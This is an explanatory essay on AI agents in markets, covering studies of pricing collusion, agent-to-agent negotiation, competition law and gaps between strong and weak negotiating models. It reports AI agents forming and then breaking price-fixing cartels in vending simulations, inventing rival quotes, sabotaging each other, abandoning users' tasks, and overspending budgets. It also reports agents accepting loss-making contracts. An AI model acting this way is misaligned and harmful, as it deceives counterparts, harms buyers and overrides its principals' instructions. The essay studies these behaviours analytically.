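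In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) studied whether collusion between AI agents outlasts the reward that led to it, and tried the same pricing prompts with two GPT-6-Luna sellers. That trial couldn't answer the question because new agents did not price competitively to begin with. If a pair kept prices high, Cahyono could not tell whether collusion had lasted or the agents were pricing as they had from the start.

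Sellers can also avoid competing by selling different things. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents choosing how much of several goods to produce divided the market between them without being told to and without communicating directly. The desk shops could do the same if one of them left chairs to the other.

### What newer models do

In the desk example, every buyer goes to the cheaper shop. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) used a market with the same rule in *How language model agents reshape price competition*. Most older pricing programs end up close to the competitive price in this market, but Gemini 3 Flash agents kept prices high when they could see every past price and set a new one each period. The agents had profit-oriented prompts and communicated only through prices. Buyers kept 15 percent of the surplus, which in the desk example would mean paying $65.50.

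When the same model worked from a summary of its own results and revised its pricing plan only every 25 or 50 periods, buyers kept 95 percent of the surplus, equivalent to a desk price of $41.50. To find out which difference mattered, Bichler and colleagues changed one feature at a time in a market where the two products differed slightly. Hiding the rival's price roughly halved the price rise, as did replacing the full history with a summary, and an inspector who read only the prompts would miss these effects.

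High prices did not always benefit both sellers equally. In one run, an agent kept its price at the maximum allowed, nearly three times the top of the competitive range. Its rival, which was configured differently, charged the same price or one step less and took 66 percent of the profit.

Agents that can talk to each other may collude explicitly. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026), three to eight Claude agents, each aiming to maximise its own profit, sold goods that they all bought at the same wholesale price. When they had a private channel, one wrote in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and they had agreed on minimum prices by the third. Without a channel, they matched each other's prices to the penny on a public listings board.

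Anthropic gives no figure for how much prices rose. The agreed minimum prices are clear evidence of collusion, but the matching prices are weaker evidence, because sellers with the same costs would also charge the same price under strong competition.

Andon Labs, which tests AI models by having them run simulated businesses, has seen similar agreements. In its Vending-Bench Arena, models run competing vending machines in the same place and can email each other. Each tries to end the year with as much money as possible. According to the website Claude World, Claude Opus 4.6 recruited all three rivals into a price-fixing cartel. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three models to propose collusion in the Arena, and that it formed cartels in nine of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations.

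These cartels were often short-lived. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol competed with Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. All three bought drinks for $1.50, and Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. After the others agreed, it charged $2.14, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026). TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* adds that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, while GPT broke two and Kimi one.

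A $2.15 floor is 43 percent above what the drinks cost, but a vending business has other costs to cover, so we can't tell from the markup how much the collusion added. The simulations are better evidence that models will propose and join cartels than of how much buyers would lose.

### Whether real markets would break it up

Laboratory markets usually have two similar sellers with the same information and goals. Real competitors differ, and *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how much that matters. Most of its agents ran on DeepSeek-R1, with instructions to maximise profit over either a long period ("patient" in the table) or a short one ("short-sighted").

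| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two short-sighted agents | About 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program that kept learning | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
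| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most differences between sellers weakened collusion considerably, but a difference in model size did not, because the larger model led on price and the smaller one followed. Adding sellers weakened collusion only once there were four or more, and even then the effect may not be reliable. In a single run by Bichler and colleagues, four Gemini agents charged the highest allowed price from the 74th period to the end.

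Some evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. Keppo and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues (2024), which found that pricing software raised profit margins only where all the local competitors had adopted it. This software was not a language model, but the result fits the idea that similar programs hold prices up together. It also suggests that a market may be safer if even one competitor does not use pricing software.

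Buyers' agents can also search widely, but they will find a cheaper desk only if someone is selling one. In Bichler and colleagues' market, every buyer already went to the cheapest seller, and the sellers' agents still kept prices high. A public list of prices helps sellers keep them high, because each shop can see when the other cuts its price.

Private bargaining is a bigger threat to collusion. In *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964), the economist George Stigler argued that cartels have trouble with discounts their members can't see. Suppose an office manager's agent asks both desk shops for a private quote on 40 desks. A shop that wins the whole order at $69 a desk makes $560 more than it would by selling half of them at $70. A price war would have to last five weeks to cancel that gain, and the other shop may never learn the winning price. A person who wants one desk has less to offer, unless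 his agent can combine his order with other people's.

Sellers' own software may also break up a cartel. Fisher (2025), a lawyer at the American Antitrust Institute, describes theoretical models in which better forecasts tempt a firm to undercut its partners when it expects high demand. In one of Bichler and colleagues' runs, an older kind of pricing program slightly undercut a Gemini agent's high prices and took 71 percent of the profit. The Gemini agent stopped charging its high price after about 200 periods.

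### When the two sides get on too well

A buyer's agent and a seller's agent have a less obvious reason to collude, because when they haggle over price, one principal's loss is the other's gain. But both principals can lose if the agents close a deal that neither principal should want. Suppose the agents agree on $55 for a desk, when a neighbour would have paid the seller $65 and the buyer could have found a similar desk elsewhere for $45. Splitting the difference seems fair, but neither agent has looked for the better offers that would have ended the talks.

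Human brokers have a reason to settle early, because they get paid only when a deal closes. In *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed* (2008), Steven Levitt and Chad Syverson found that American estate agents kept their own homes on the market about nine and a half days longer than clients' comparable homes and sold them for about 3.7 percent more. An online marketplace that supplies both the buyer's and the seller's agents could have the same incentive. If it charges 5 percent on each sale, it earns $2.75 from a desk sold for $55 and nothing from a failed negotiation.

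Two agents might also settle too easily because they run on the same model and find each other's proposals reasonable, or because developers have trained them to be agreeable. The evidence for this is thin. The nearest example is a software task in Anthropic's study. Three copies of one Claude model were each told to rewrite the same program in a different language. None knew about the others at first, and they began by sabotaging each other's work. With Claude Mythos 5, 98 percent of 120 runs ended in a truce. In several, the agents held a contest for the best-performing version, and the losers gave up their users' task. One agent had looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour its own version.

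So agents can put a deal with each other ahead of their instructions. But these agents' users had given them conflicting orders, and a compromise was probably better than continued sabotage. In a desk sale, by contrast, either agent can leave the negotiation.

Bargaining experiments give mixed evidence of collusion between copies of the same model. The GPT-4.1-mini sellers that gave away the whole surplus in the simulated house sale were facing copies of themselves, but the buyers conceded very little in return, so this looks more like weak bargaining than collusion. When copies of other models knew each other's limits, they often took as much as they could get. The Claude agents in Anthropic's study also played a repeated game in which each could cooperate or betray the others. They all chose the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same time, which lowered everyone's rewards. Running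 on the same model makes agents behave alike, but they may all behave greedily.

Agents in the Diagon market may have shown some favouritism, since they avoided other model families once they could tell the families apart. The agents that gave way in Project Swap also put the group ahead of their own principals, though most participants would probably have approved.

Researchers could directly test whether shared models lead to collusion by giving a seller's agent the same instructions in two negotiations, one with a buyer's agent built on the same model and one with a buyer's agent built on a different model. Both the buyer and the seller would have outside offers. If shared models do lead to collusion, agents that share a model should close more deals that leave the buyer or the seller worse off than an outside offer would have.

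Until somebody runs that test, disclosure would be an easy precaution. US agency law generally forbids a human agent to act for both sides of a deal unless both principals know and consent. A marketplace could apply the same rule when one company supplies both agents.

### Who is outside the deal

The grower and the grocer cooperate because each expects the other to remember how the last delivery went, and shoppers get fresh fruit as a result. For the same reason, two growers could cooperate to keep the price of strawberries high, and shoppers would pay more.

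Almost anything that makes agents better trading partners can therefore make them better cartel members. The long memory that helps a buyer avoid cheats also lets a cartel notice who has cut prices. Agents sharing a computer sometimes gave up a better slot to honour an earlier deal. This seemed admirable, but the same loyalty from GPT-5.6 Sol to its partners would have kept the $2.15 price floor in place. *Worse Together* found that groups did better when one agent served everyone, but a single agent that set prices for every desk shop would be a monopolist.

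Making agents less trustworthy would be a poor remedy for collusion. Claude Opus 5, which broke the most truces, also invented rival quotes when negotiating with suppliers. Drinks buyers may have gained a little from the broken truces, but honest suppliers lost from the same habit of saying whatever made it money.

It would make more sense for an agent to cooperate with the party its principal is trading with and compete with its principal's rivals. At least one model has moved in that direction. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 joined fewer cartels than earlier models and showed no sign of their deception. When it ran a business alone, it also earned much less than they had. Its better behaviour may not explain the lower earnings, but a principal choosing an agent by profit would pick an earlier model.

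A rival can also be a trading partner. Claude Fable 5 planned to sell stock wholesale to a competitor so that it could dictate the competitor's prices, and described this as "locking him into a dependent relationship". Someone who saw only the orders might have taken this for an ordinary supply agreement. A grower who buys berries from a neighbour to fill a large order has a good reason to discuss the price of those berries with her, but not what the two of them will charge the grocer.

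The mandate can make that distinction with an instruction such as "You may agree what we pay another grower, but never what either of us will charge customers." This is clear enough for a model to follow, and in tests by Keppo and colleagues GPT-5-mini responded to explicit instructions to avoid collusion. A model's knowledge of the law is a weaker safeguard. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but later moved towards similar coordination anyway, including proposing to split up products. Software that blocks messages between competing sellers would be more dependable than a prompt, though it wouldn't stop agents from coordinating by watching prices.

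### What competition law can reach

American, European and British law all forbid competitors to agree on prices, but none of them makes it illegal merely to watch a rival's prices and respond to them, whether a person or a program does it.

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only if there is an agreement. If real companies' agents exchanged emails like those in the vending simulation, the emails would be strong evidence of an agreement, and breaking it the same day would be no defence. Even an unanswered proposal can be risky, because the Federal Trade Commission has treated invitations to fix prices as an unfair method of competition. A company also can't expect to blame its software. In a 2026 speech quoted by Fish and colleagues, Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department said that "'The model did it' is not compliance." But if two agents never communicate and both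 refrain from cutting prices, there may be no agreement to prosecute. Calvano and colleagues warned in 2020 that this kind of collusion would escape antitrust policy.

Collusion is harder to judge when sellers share software. The Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, over its use of competing landlords' private data. In November 2025 the department proposed a settlement that would restrict that use. In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group* (2025), a federal appeals court ruled for Las Vegas hotels that had each licensed the same pricing software, because buying the same product did not by itself restrain trade.

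California went further with AB 325, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The law forbids using a "common" pricing algorithm as part of an agreement that restrains trade, and it forbids coercing another business into adopting the prices such an algorithm recommends. Cleary Gottlieb's *California’s Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing* explains that an algorithm is "common" if two or more parties use it and it takes competitors' data into account. The data count even if they are public, according to Alston & Bird (2025).

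If both desk shops rented agents from the same company, and the agents read each other's listed prices, the shops might well be using a common pricing algorithm. But they would break the law only if there was also an agreement or coercion. Three lawyers at Sheppard Mullin therefore expect the law to add little to existing rules in practice, according to PYMNTS's summary of their analysis.

The change in court procedure may matter more. Someone who sues under California's antitrust act no longer has to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action by each seller. This makes it easier to get past the first stage of a lawsuit and obtain the companies' records, which could include their agents' prompts and messages. Morgan Lewis' *California’s Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Amendments to the Cartwright Act Take Effect* (2026) says it is unclear whether federal courts will apply the easier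 standard.

Article 101 of the European Union's main treaty also bans "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly replace competition with cooperation without reaching a full agreement. But in the *Wood Pulp* case (1993), the EU's top court held that parallel prices prove such a practice only if nothing else plausibly explains them. In *Eturas* (2016), a booking platform sent travel agencies a message announcing a limit on discounts. The court said that agencies that knew about the message could be presumed to have taken part unless they distanced themselves from it. AI agents could make this problem common, since a seller's agent might read and log a rival's proposal without any person noticing. The European Commission said in its 2023 guidelines that firms remain liable for prices set by their algorithms, much as they are for employees under their control.

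EU regulators can also act before collusion begins, by blocking a merger that would make it easier. Under the *Airtours* judgment (2002), they have to show that the remaining firms could monitor each other, punish any firm that stopped cooperating, and withstand the reactions of customers and outside competitors. Pricing agents could make the first two much easier to show. Keppo and colleagues suggest that merger reviews should also ask whether a deal would leave the sellers with more similar pricing goals.

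The United Kingdom's Competition Act 1998 has a similar ban. In 2016, the Competition and Markets Authority fined an online poster seller, Trod, £163,371 for agreeing with a rival not to undercut each other on Amazon. People at the two companies had made the agreement themselves and used repricing software to carry it out.

British regulators have another power that is better suited to dealing with tacit collusion. Under the Enterprise Act 2002, they can investigate a whole market and order changes even if no firm has broken the law. In 2014, the Competition Commission found that Britain's three largest cement producers were coordinating. It ordered one of them to sell a plant and restricted letters announcing price rises to customers, because the letters also helped producers signal their plans to each other. Regulators could use the same power to limit what pricing agents see of their rivals'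 prices, though this might also make it harder for buyers to compare prices.

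## Strong and weak agents: who gets the better price

A buyer who can't easily compare prices has to rely on his agent's bargaining, and some agents bargain much better than others. Suppose the desk seller's agent runs on a leading model and the buyer's on an old, cheap one. The seller may get most of the $30 surplus even if neither agent lies or colludes, and the buyer may never find out.

### One market, run four times

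The clearest evidence with real goods comes from Project Deal. In December 2025, Anthropic gave 69 of its San Francisco employees $100 each and let Claude agents trade the employees' belongings on the company's Slack. The agents offered more than 500 items, including a snowboard, a broken folding bike and 19 ping-pong balls.

The company ran four versions of the market at the same time, with the same people, goods and instructions. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's leading model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Only one of the all-Opus versions was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the participants then met to hand over the goods. They didn't learn which version was real, or how the versions differed, until they had completed a survey.

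In the mixed markets, participants completed about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku (2.07, p = 0.001). Across all four markets, Opus sellers got $2.68 more for the same item, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. Either advantage was about a fifth of the median price of $12, or about an eighth of the average price of $20.05, which a few expensive items had raised.

The gaps were much larger for some items. The same buyer paid the same seller $65 for the broken bike when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and got $65 after several agents bid for it, while Haiku asked $40 and came down to $35.

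The price effects are less certain than the effect on the number of deals. People were assigned models at random, but their agents were not randomly paired to trade. If Opus agents found keener buyers, some of the $2.68 came from better searching rather than better haggling. Opus agents' items were also about seven percentage points more likely to sell, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.057).

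Instructions mattered much less. One participant, Mark, wanted his colleagues to think of him as nice, while another, Brian, told his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Sellers who asked for aggression got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic allowed for that, the gain shrank to about $1, which could easily have been chance. Buyers who asked for aggression paid 56 cents more than others, which could also easily have been chance. Anthropic later found in Project Swap that the choice of model mattered more than instructions. How hard Mark's colleagues had to bargain with him probably depended more on the model he happened to get than on his wish to be nice.

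### A loss that nobody notices

Participants rated the fairness of individual deals on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant the deal favoured neither side. Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus had bought and sold for them and 11 preferred Haiku's results. If each person had chosen by coin toss, the split would be at least that uneven about a third of the time.

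These ratings show no clear effect from a price gap of about a fifth of the median, but some people may still have felt badly treated. A comparison of 28 people could easily miss a modest preference for Opus. Averages can also hide complaints, since a deal that is unfair to the buyer and another that is unfair to the seller can average out to 4.

Participants also had more information than a real customer would, because the survey showed them what their agents had bought and sold in all four markets. In an ordinary market, someone whose agent sells an old bike for $38 never sees that a better agent would have got $65. But the survey didn't tell participants how the markets differed, and the lists could vary in items as well as prices, which may have made the price gap hard to see.

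A buyer would learn only slowly from experience which of two agents gets better prices. Suppose the prices he pays for similar items vary by about $10 (one standard deviation) for reasons unrelated to the agent. To detect a $2.45 difference between the agents with reasonable confidence, he would need about 2 × (2 × 10/2.45)², or 133, purchases through each. A large retailer could collect that many in a day, but a household might need decades.

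In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that organisations learn about their failings when customers leave or complain. A customer who doesn't notice that his weak agent got him a bad deal does neither, and he has no reason to warn his friends. He stays with the company that supplied the agent and still thinks well of the counterpart that benefited.

This also removes a reason for restraint. The Haitian market women who went easy on regular customers in a shortage could expect those customers to notice. When nobody notices a loss, p, the chance of detection in the strawberry grower's calculation, is close to zero, and no amount of future business gives the stronger side a reason to hold back.

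### Three larger tests

Project Deal compared two models from one company in a friendly market. Three simulations included more models, though their agents had only imaginary stakes.

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba bargain over 50 products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. Every model bought from and sold to every other. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost.

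When copies of DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest models, bargained with each other, the buyer got an average discount of 6.1 percent. GPT-3.5, the weakest, got 3.0 percent when it bought from R1 and gave R1 17.4 percent when it sold. Weak buyers paid 1 to 2 percent more than R1 did when buying from R1, while weak sellers took in 7 to 14 percent less. The seller figures are for revenue, so profits would fall by a larger percentage. If a shop pays $80 for an item it normally sells for $100, a 14 percent lower price cuts its profit by 70 percent.

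Buyers' agents also exceeded their budgets. Some budgets were too low for any sensible deal, and the agent should have walked away. Qwen2.5-7B instead overspent in 11.8 percent of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6.3 percent, compared with 2 to 3 percent for GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. GPT-4o-mini, a poor negotiator by other measures, had the lowest rate, 0.4 percent, so a better negotiator isn't always better at staying within budget. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes an agent that had $500 to spend on a $1,000 iPhone and agreed to pay $900. A simple spending cap in code would have blocked that purchase.

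*When LLM Agents Negotiate* reports 9,840 supply-chain negotiations using nine mostly newer models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A supplier that made a product for $30 a unit bargained with a retailer that could sell it for $60. They had up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment, and only the retailer knew whether demand was high or low.

Nearly all of these negotiations ended in agreement, but some agents accepted contracts that would lose their principal money, even though both sides had orders to refuse them. When copies of GPT-4o-mini bargained with each other, at least one side accepted such a contract 36 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for Qwen2.5-14B. Neither model reasons step by step before it answers. The mid-range and leading models do, and their rate was below 1 percent.

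So a stronger model was safer, but it didn't always win the larger share. Among OpenAI's models, the stronger one did. GPT-5-mini got 35 percent of the surplus when it bought from GPT-5.2, and GPT-5.2 got 52 percent when it was the buyer. But Alibaba's leading model, Qwen3-Max, kept only 27 percent when it sold to the leading models of OpenAI and Google. Google's Gemini 3 Pro kept 48 percent when it sold to the other two leading models.

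In December 2026, Yale publicised an analysis of 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models, according to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026). The announcement didn't name the paper or the models, but it almost certainly referred to *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026), a Yale-led paper with the same numbers. Its agents bargained over 600 products from Craigslist and Amazon listings, and each model played both buyer and seller against all five models, including itself. The seller posted a price, the buyer responded, and they had ten rounds to reach a deal. For 400 of the products, some price would have suited both sides. The table shows how the models divided the surplus when they reached a deal on one of these products.

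| Model | Share of surplus as buyer | Share of surplus as seller |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47% | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 58% |

In the desk sale, an o3 buyer would get about $14 of the $30 surplus on average and a Gemini 2.5 Flash buyer about $7. The $7 difference is roughly 12 percent of a $55 price, which is close to the gap in Project Deal. The most lopsided pairing was a Flash buyer with an o3 seller, in which the buyer would get about $3.50.

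Hard bargaining didn't lose o3 many deals. As a seller it opened at about three times its cost, while the others opened at about twice theirs, but it came down quickly and closed 96 percent of possible sales. Flash conceded fastest as a buyer and still closed the fewest deals, 86 percent. Warm agents reached agreement more often in the MIT competition, but their prompts asked for friendliness, which an agent can show without giving up much money, whereas Bergemann and colleagues measured how quickly agents conceded.

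The Yale and consumer studies used only models from 2025 or earlier, so their results are better evidence that agents can differ greatly than of how much today's leading models differ.

### Where the gap comes from

Even two copies of the same model can divide a surplus unequally. When o3 sold to itself in the Yale study, the seller got 68 percent, probably in part because sellers always named the first price. Two copies of DeepSeek-V3 split the surplus almost evenly. In the supply-chain study, the buyer got 91 percent when Qwen3-Max bargained with itself and 38 percent when GPT-5.2 did. So a model can do better in one role than the other, and a firm that tests its agent only as a buyer may overestimate how well it will sell.

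The seller's choice of model can also matter more than the buyer's. Zhu and colleagues found that changing the buyer's model against a GPT-3.5 seller moved the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points, while changing the seller's model against a GPT-3.5 buyer moved it by up to 14.9 points.

Patience had a large effect in the supply-chain study. Here δ is what a dollar won in the next round of offers is worth to an agent now. In a model that the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, two sides take turns making offers, and the side that opens gets

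(1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂)

of the surplus, where δ₁ is its own patience and δ₂ is the other side's. If both are 0.9, the opener gets 53 percent. If the opener's is 0.9 and the other side's is 0.4, the opener gets 94 percent, because the other side would rather accept a little now than wait for more.

More patient agents got a larger share, as theory predicts, but the effect was smaller than predicted. With those two values, theory predicts that a patient buyer in the supply-chain game will get about 91 percent, but the buyer got 71 percent. When the seller was the patient one, the buyer got 40 percent, compared with a predicted 13 percent or so. All nine models settled closer to an even split than theory predicts, which may be a form of fairness or simply a habit of meeting halfway.

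In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, patience, model tier, the buyer's type and who went first together explained only about 15 percent of the variation in these shares. Patience accounted for 90 percent of that explained variation, or about 14 percent of the total. Each agent also knew exactly how patient the other was. In a real market, an agent can say that its principal is in no hurry, but the counterpart needn't believe it.

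Agents exchange offers in seconds, so even a buyer who needs a desk this week can try for a better price by telling his agent to bargain as though there were no hurry. If every buyer and seller does this, though, nobody gets a larger share of the gains, and negotiations may take longer.

This may explain why prompts seem powerful in some experiments and weak in others. The word "aggressive" did little in Project Deal. Sellers who used it got $6 more, but apparently because they had set higher asking prices. Patience, like an asking price, is a number in the prompt, and an agent can act on a number more directly than on an adjective.

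Giving an agent a budget can also hurt the principal. In the consumer study, agents with budgets at or above the retail price tended to accept the first offer they could afford. The average discount was nearly nine percentage points smaller with the highest budgets than with the lowest. Some agents revealed a generous budget when the seller asked about it, then paid more than the retail price. The desk buyer would do better to give his agent a target price than to tell it his budget.

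Information is the least dependable advantage. In the grocery experiment described earlier, agents that knew both sides' limits got the smaller share. In the supply-chain study, retailers with high demand could have gained by pretending demand was low, but they seldom tried. A human dealer would probably have exploited such knowledge more.

### What car buyers faced before agents

Buyers paid unequal prices long before AI negotiators existed. In *Race and Gender Discrimination in Bargaining for a New Car* (1995), Ian Ayres and Peter Siegelman reported on 38 testers who bargained for cars at 153 dealerships in the Chicago area. The testers worked in pairs, with a white man paired with a white woman, a Black woman or a Black man. Both asked for the same model at the same dealership, followed the same bargaining script and gave similar accounts of their jobs and finances.

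Dealers' final offers were about $1,100 higher for Black men than for white men, about $410 higher for Black women, and about $90 higher for white women. The testers didn't buy the cars, so these are differences in quoted prices rather than prices paid.

The testers all used the same script, so unequal skill can't explain these results. Ayres and Siegelman thought dealers might be using race and sex to guess how much a customer would pay, though their data didn't clearly favour any one explanation. A better script alone would therefore not have closed the gap. The testers would also have needed a way to bargain without the dealer seeing them.

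In *Consumer Information and Discrimination* (2003), Fiona Scott Morton, Florian Zettelmeyer and Jorge Silva-Risso studied actual car sales. Black and Hispanic customers who shopped in the ordinary way paid about 2 percent more than other customers, and differences in income, education and neighbourhood explained much of this gap. Black and Hispanic customers who used an online buying service paid nearly the same as white customers.

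An agent such as CarEdge's could go further and handle the whole negotiation, so the dealer never hears the customer's voice. But a name, a postcode or a credit check may still reveal who the customer is. Imas and his co-authors found that traits such as gender can also affect the bargaining through the customer's instructions, even if nobody mentions them.

### A negotiator for everyone, or a better one for the rich

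Optimists expect agents to give a skilled negotiator to people who have never had one. *PieArena Language Agents Negotiating Against Yale MBAs* reports that its agents outperform trained Yale MBAs in the business-school exercises described earlier. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* found that language models only matched people in total gains in its games. Either result would be good enough for someone who hates haggling and pays the listed price.

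Even a weak agent can help a buyer who would otherwise pay the retail price without asking for a discount. GPT-3.5 got 3 percent off from a much stronger seller. Agents also don't get tired or embarrassed. Bergemann and colleagues cite a study of more than 25 million eBay negotiations in which patient buyers paid less and experienced traders got more of the surplus.

However, if most customers' agents get 5 percent off, a shop can respond by raising its labelled prices by about 5 percent, and anyone without an agent then pays more than before. The consumer study held retail prices fixed, so it couldn't measure this. Access to negotiation can also depend on the stronger party. Walmart's small suppliers got their chance to negotiate when Walmart offered them its own chatbot.

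The richest people and firms may buy the best agents, and Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) warn in *Virtual Agent Economies* that trade between agents could make inequality worse. At the prices in the Yale study, though, a strong agent was cheap. OpenAI charged $2 per million tokens (pieces of text) that o3 read and $8 per million that it wrote. A negotiation that takes 50,000 tokens of reading and 10,000 of writing would cost 18 cents with o3 and between 2 and 3 cents with DeepSeek-V3. If o3's private reasoning tripled the amount it wrote, the cost would rise to 34 cents, still far less than the $2.45 that Opus saved on an average purchase in Project Deal.

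A model's price was also a poor guide to how well it bargained. GPT-4.1 had the same listed price per token as o3 but got 58 percent of the surplus as a seller, while o3 got 77 percent. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the worst buyer of the five models, yet as a seller it matched GPT-4.1, which cost several times as much.

Money is more likely to matter because it pays for testing. A large retailer can run thousands of trial negotiations, choose one model for buying and another for selling, and adjust its prompts until they work, while the desk buyer sees one price at a time. On this evidence, the widest gap will probably be between principals who can measure their agents' results and those who can't, which often means between companies and their customers.

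Poorer buyers could still lose more from a weak agent. In the Yale study, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 17 percent of the surplus when its limit was in the lowest fifth and 30 percent when the limit was in the highest fifth. In the consumer study, agents went over budget only when the budget was below the retail price, and people with such budgets are the least able to absorb a mistake. A good agent also can't replace an outside option. If a buyer needs a desk by tomorrow and only one shop has one, o3 can't do much for him.

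### What would narrow the gap, and at what cost

A marketplace or a public body could give everyone the same strong model. Running it would cost cents per negotiation, and someone would have to keep it up to date. But copies of one model don't necessarily divide the surplus equally, so the operator would have to check that its model didn't favour sellers. A trick that fooled one agent would also fool the others, and similar agents may find it easier to keep prices high together.

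A free model that anyone can run would leave people less dependent on one operator. Bergemann and colleagues trained small open models from Alibaba, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, to bargain. Training on example negotiations roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus but reduced the number of deals they closed. A second stage, in which they learned by bargaining against GPT-4.1, brought the number of deals back up but lost some of the gain in surplus share.

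**Posted prices.** If every customer pays the posted price, a buyer with a weak agent pays no more than one with a strong agent. But posting a price can reduce the total gain from trade. In the game in which a buyer and a seller each value a desk at somewhere between $0 and $100, they gained about $14.06 per meeting between them, or $7.03 each, when both bluffed equally well. If the seller instead posts the price that is best for her and refuses to negotiate, the total falls to $12.50, because her price is too high for some buyers who value the desk more than she does. She then gets $8.33 on average and the buyer gets $4.17, which is less than the $7.03 he would get if he negotiated through an agent as good as hers.

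Competition between shops would bring the posted price down, unless their pricing agents tracked each other's prices and didn't undercut them. A single posted price would also end the desk seller's discount for regular customers. She could post a second price of $50 for them, but she would have to decide who counts as a regular, and she couldn't make an exception for someone who had just lost his job.

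Jiaxin Pei, who worked on the consumer study, thinks firms should be more open about their use of AI and that this may need government action, according to Stanford HAI. Telling customers that they are dealing with an agent costs a firm almost nothing, and customers who know may bargain more carefully.

Telling each side which model the other uses is riskier. For some products in the Yale study, no price could have suited both sides. When o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 sellers still agreed to a loss-making deal in 11.5 percent of these cases, while o3 sellers never did. An agent told that it was facing GPT-4.1 would therefore have reason to push for a better price. In the Diagon market, though, agents gained nothing from knowing which model they faced.

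Telling the principal how his own agent performs would be more useful. A marketplace could replay a sample of his negotiations with another model as his agent, as Anthropic did in Project Deal, and report that he had paid, say, $2.45 more per purchase than he needed to. The computing would cost little, but the replay would need the other side's mandate, including its reservation price, so someone both sides trusted would have to run it. A company that sells a weak agent also has little reason to pay for the test.

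A neutral AI mediator could propose a price to both sides, as in the framework that MIT Sloan describes. Skill at haggling would then matter less. The mediator that Erdogan and colleagues tested came close to the largest possible total gain, but it knew everyone's true values and had no instructions about dividing the gain fairly.

Real principals would have to report their own limits. If the mediator chose the price halfway between the two reports, each side would have the same reason to bluff as before. A mediator would also store the limits of thousands of people, and a dishonest operator could sell that information to the shops.

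An auction avoids some of these problems when several people want the same thing. Tomašev and colleagues consider auctions as a way for agents to allocate resources fairly. If the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, and the bidders don't collude, a buyer can do no better than bid what the desk is worth to him. Even a weak agent can follow that rule. But an auction with one bidder can't set a useful price, and many desks, like many farm deliveries, have only one serious buyer on the day.

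Auctions and mediators also use only the information their rules allow. If the desk seller wants her oldest customer to have the desk for $50, an auction will still sell it to the highest bidder, and a mediator will quote him the same price as a stranger unless she tells it who he is.
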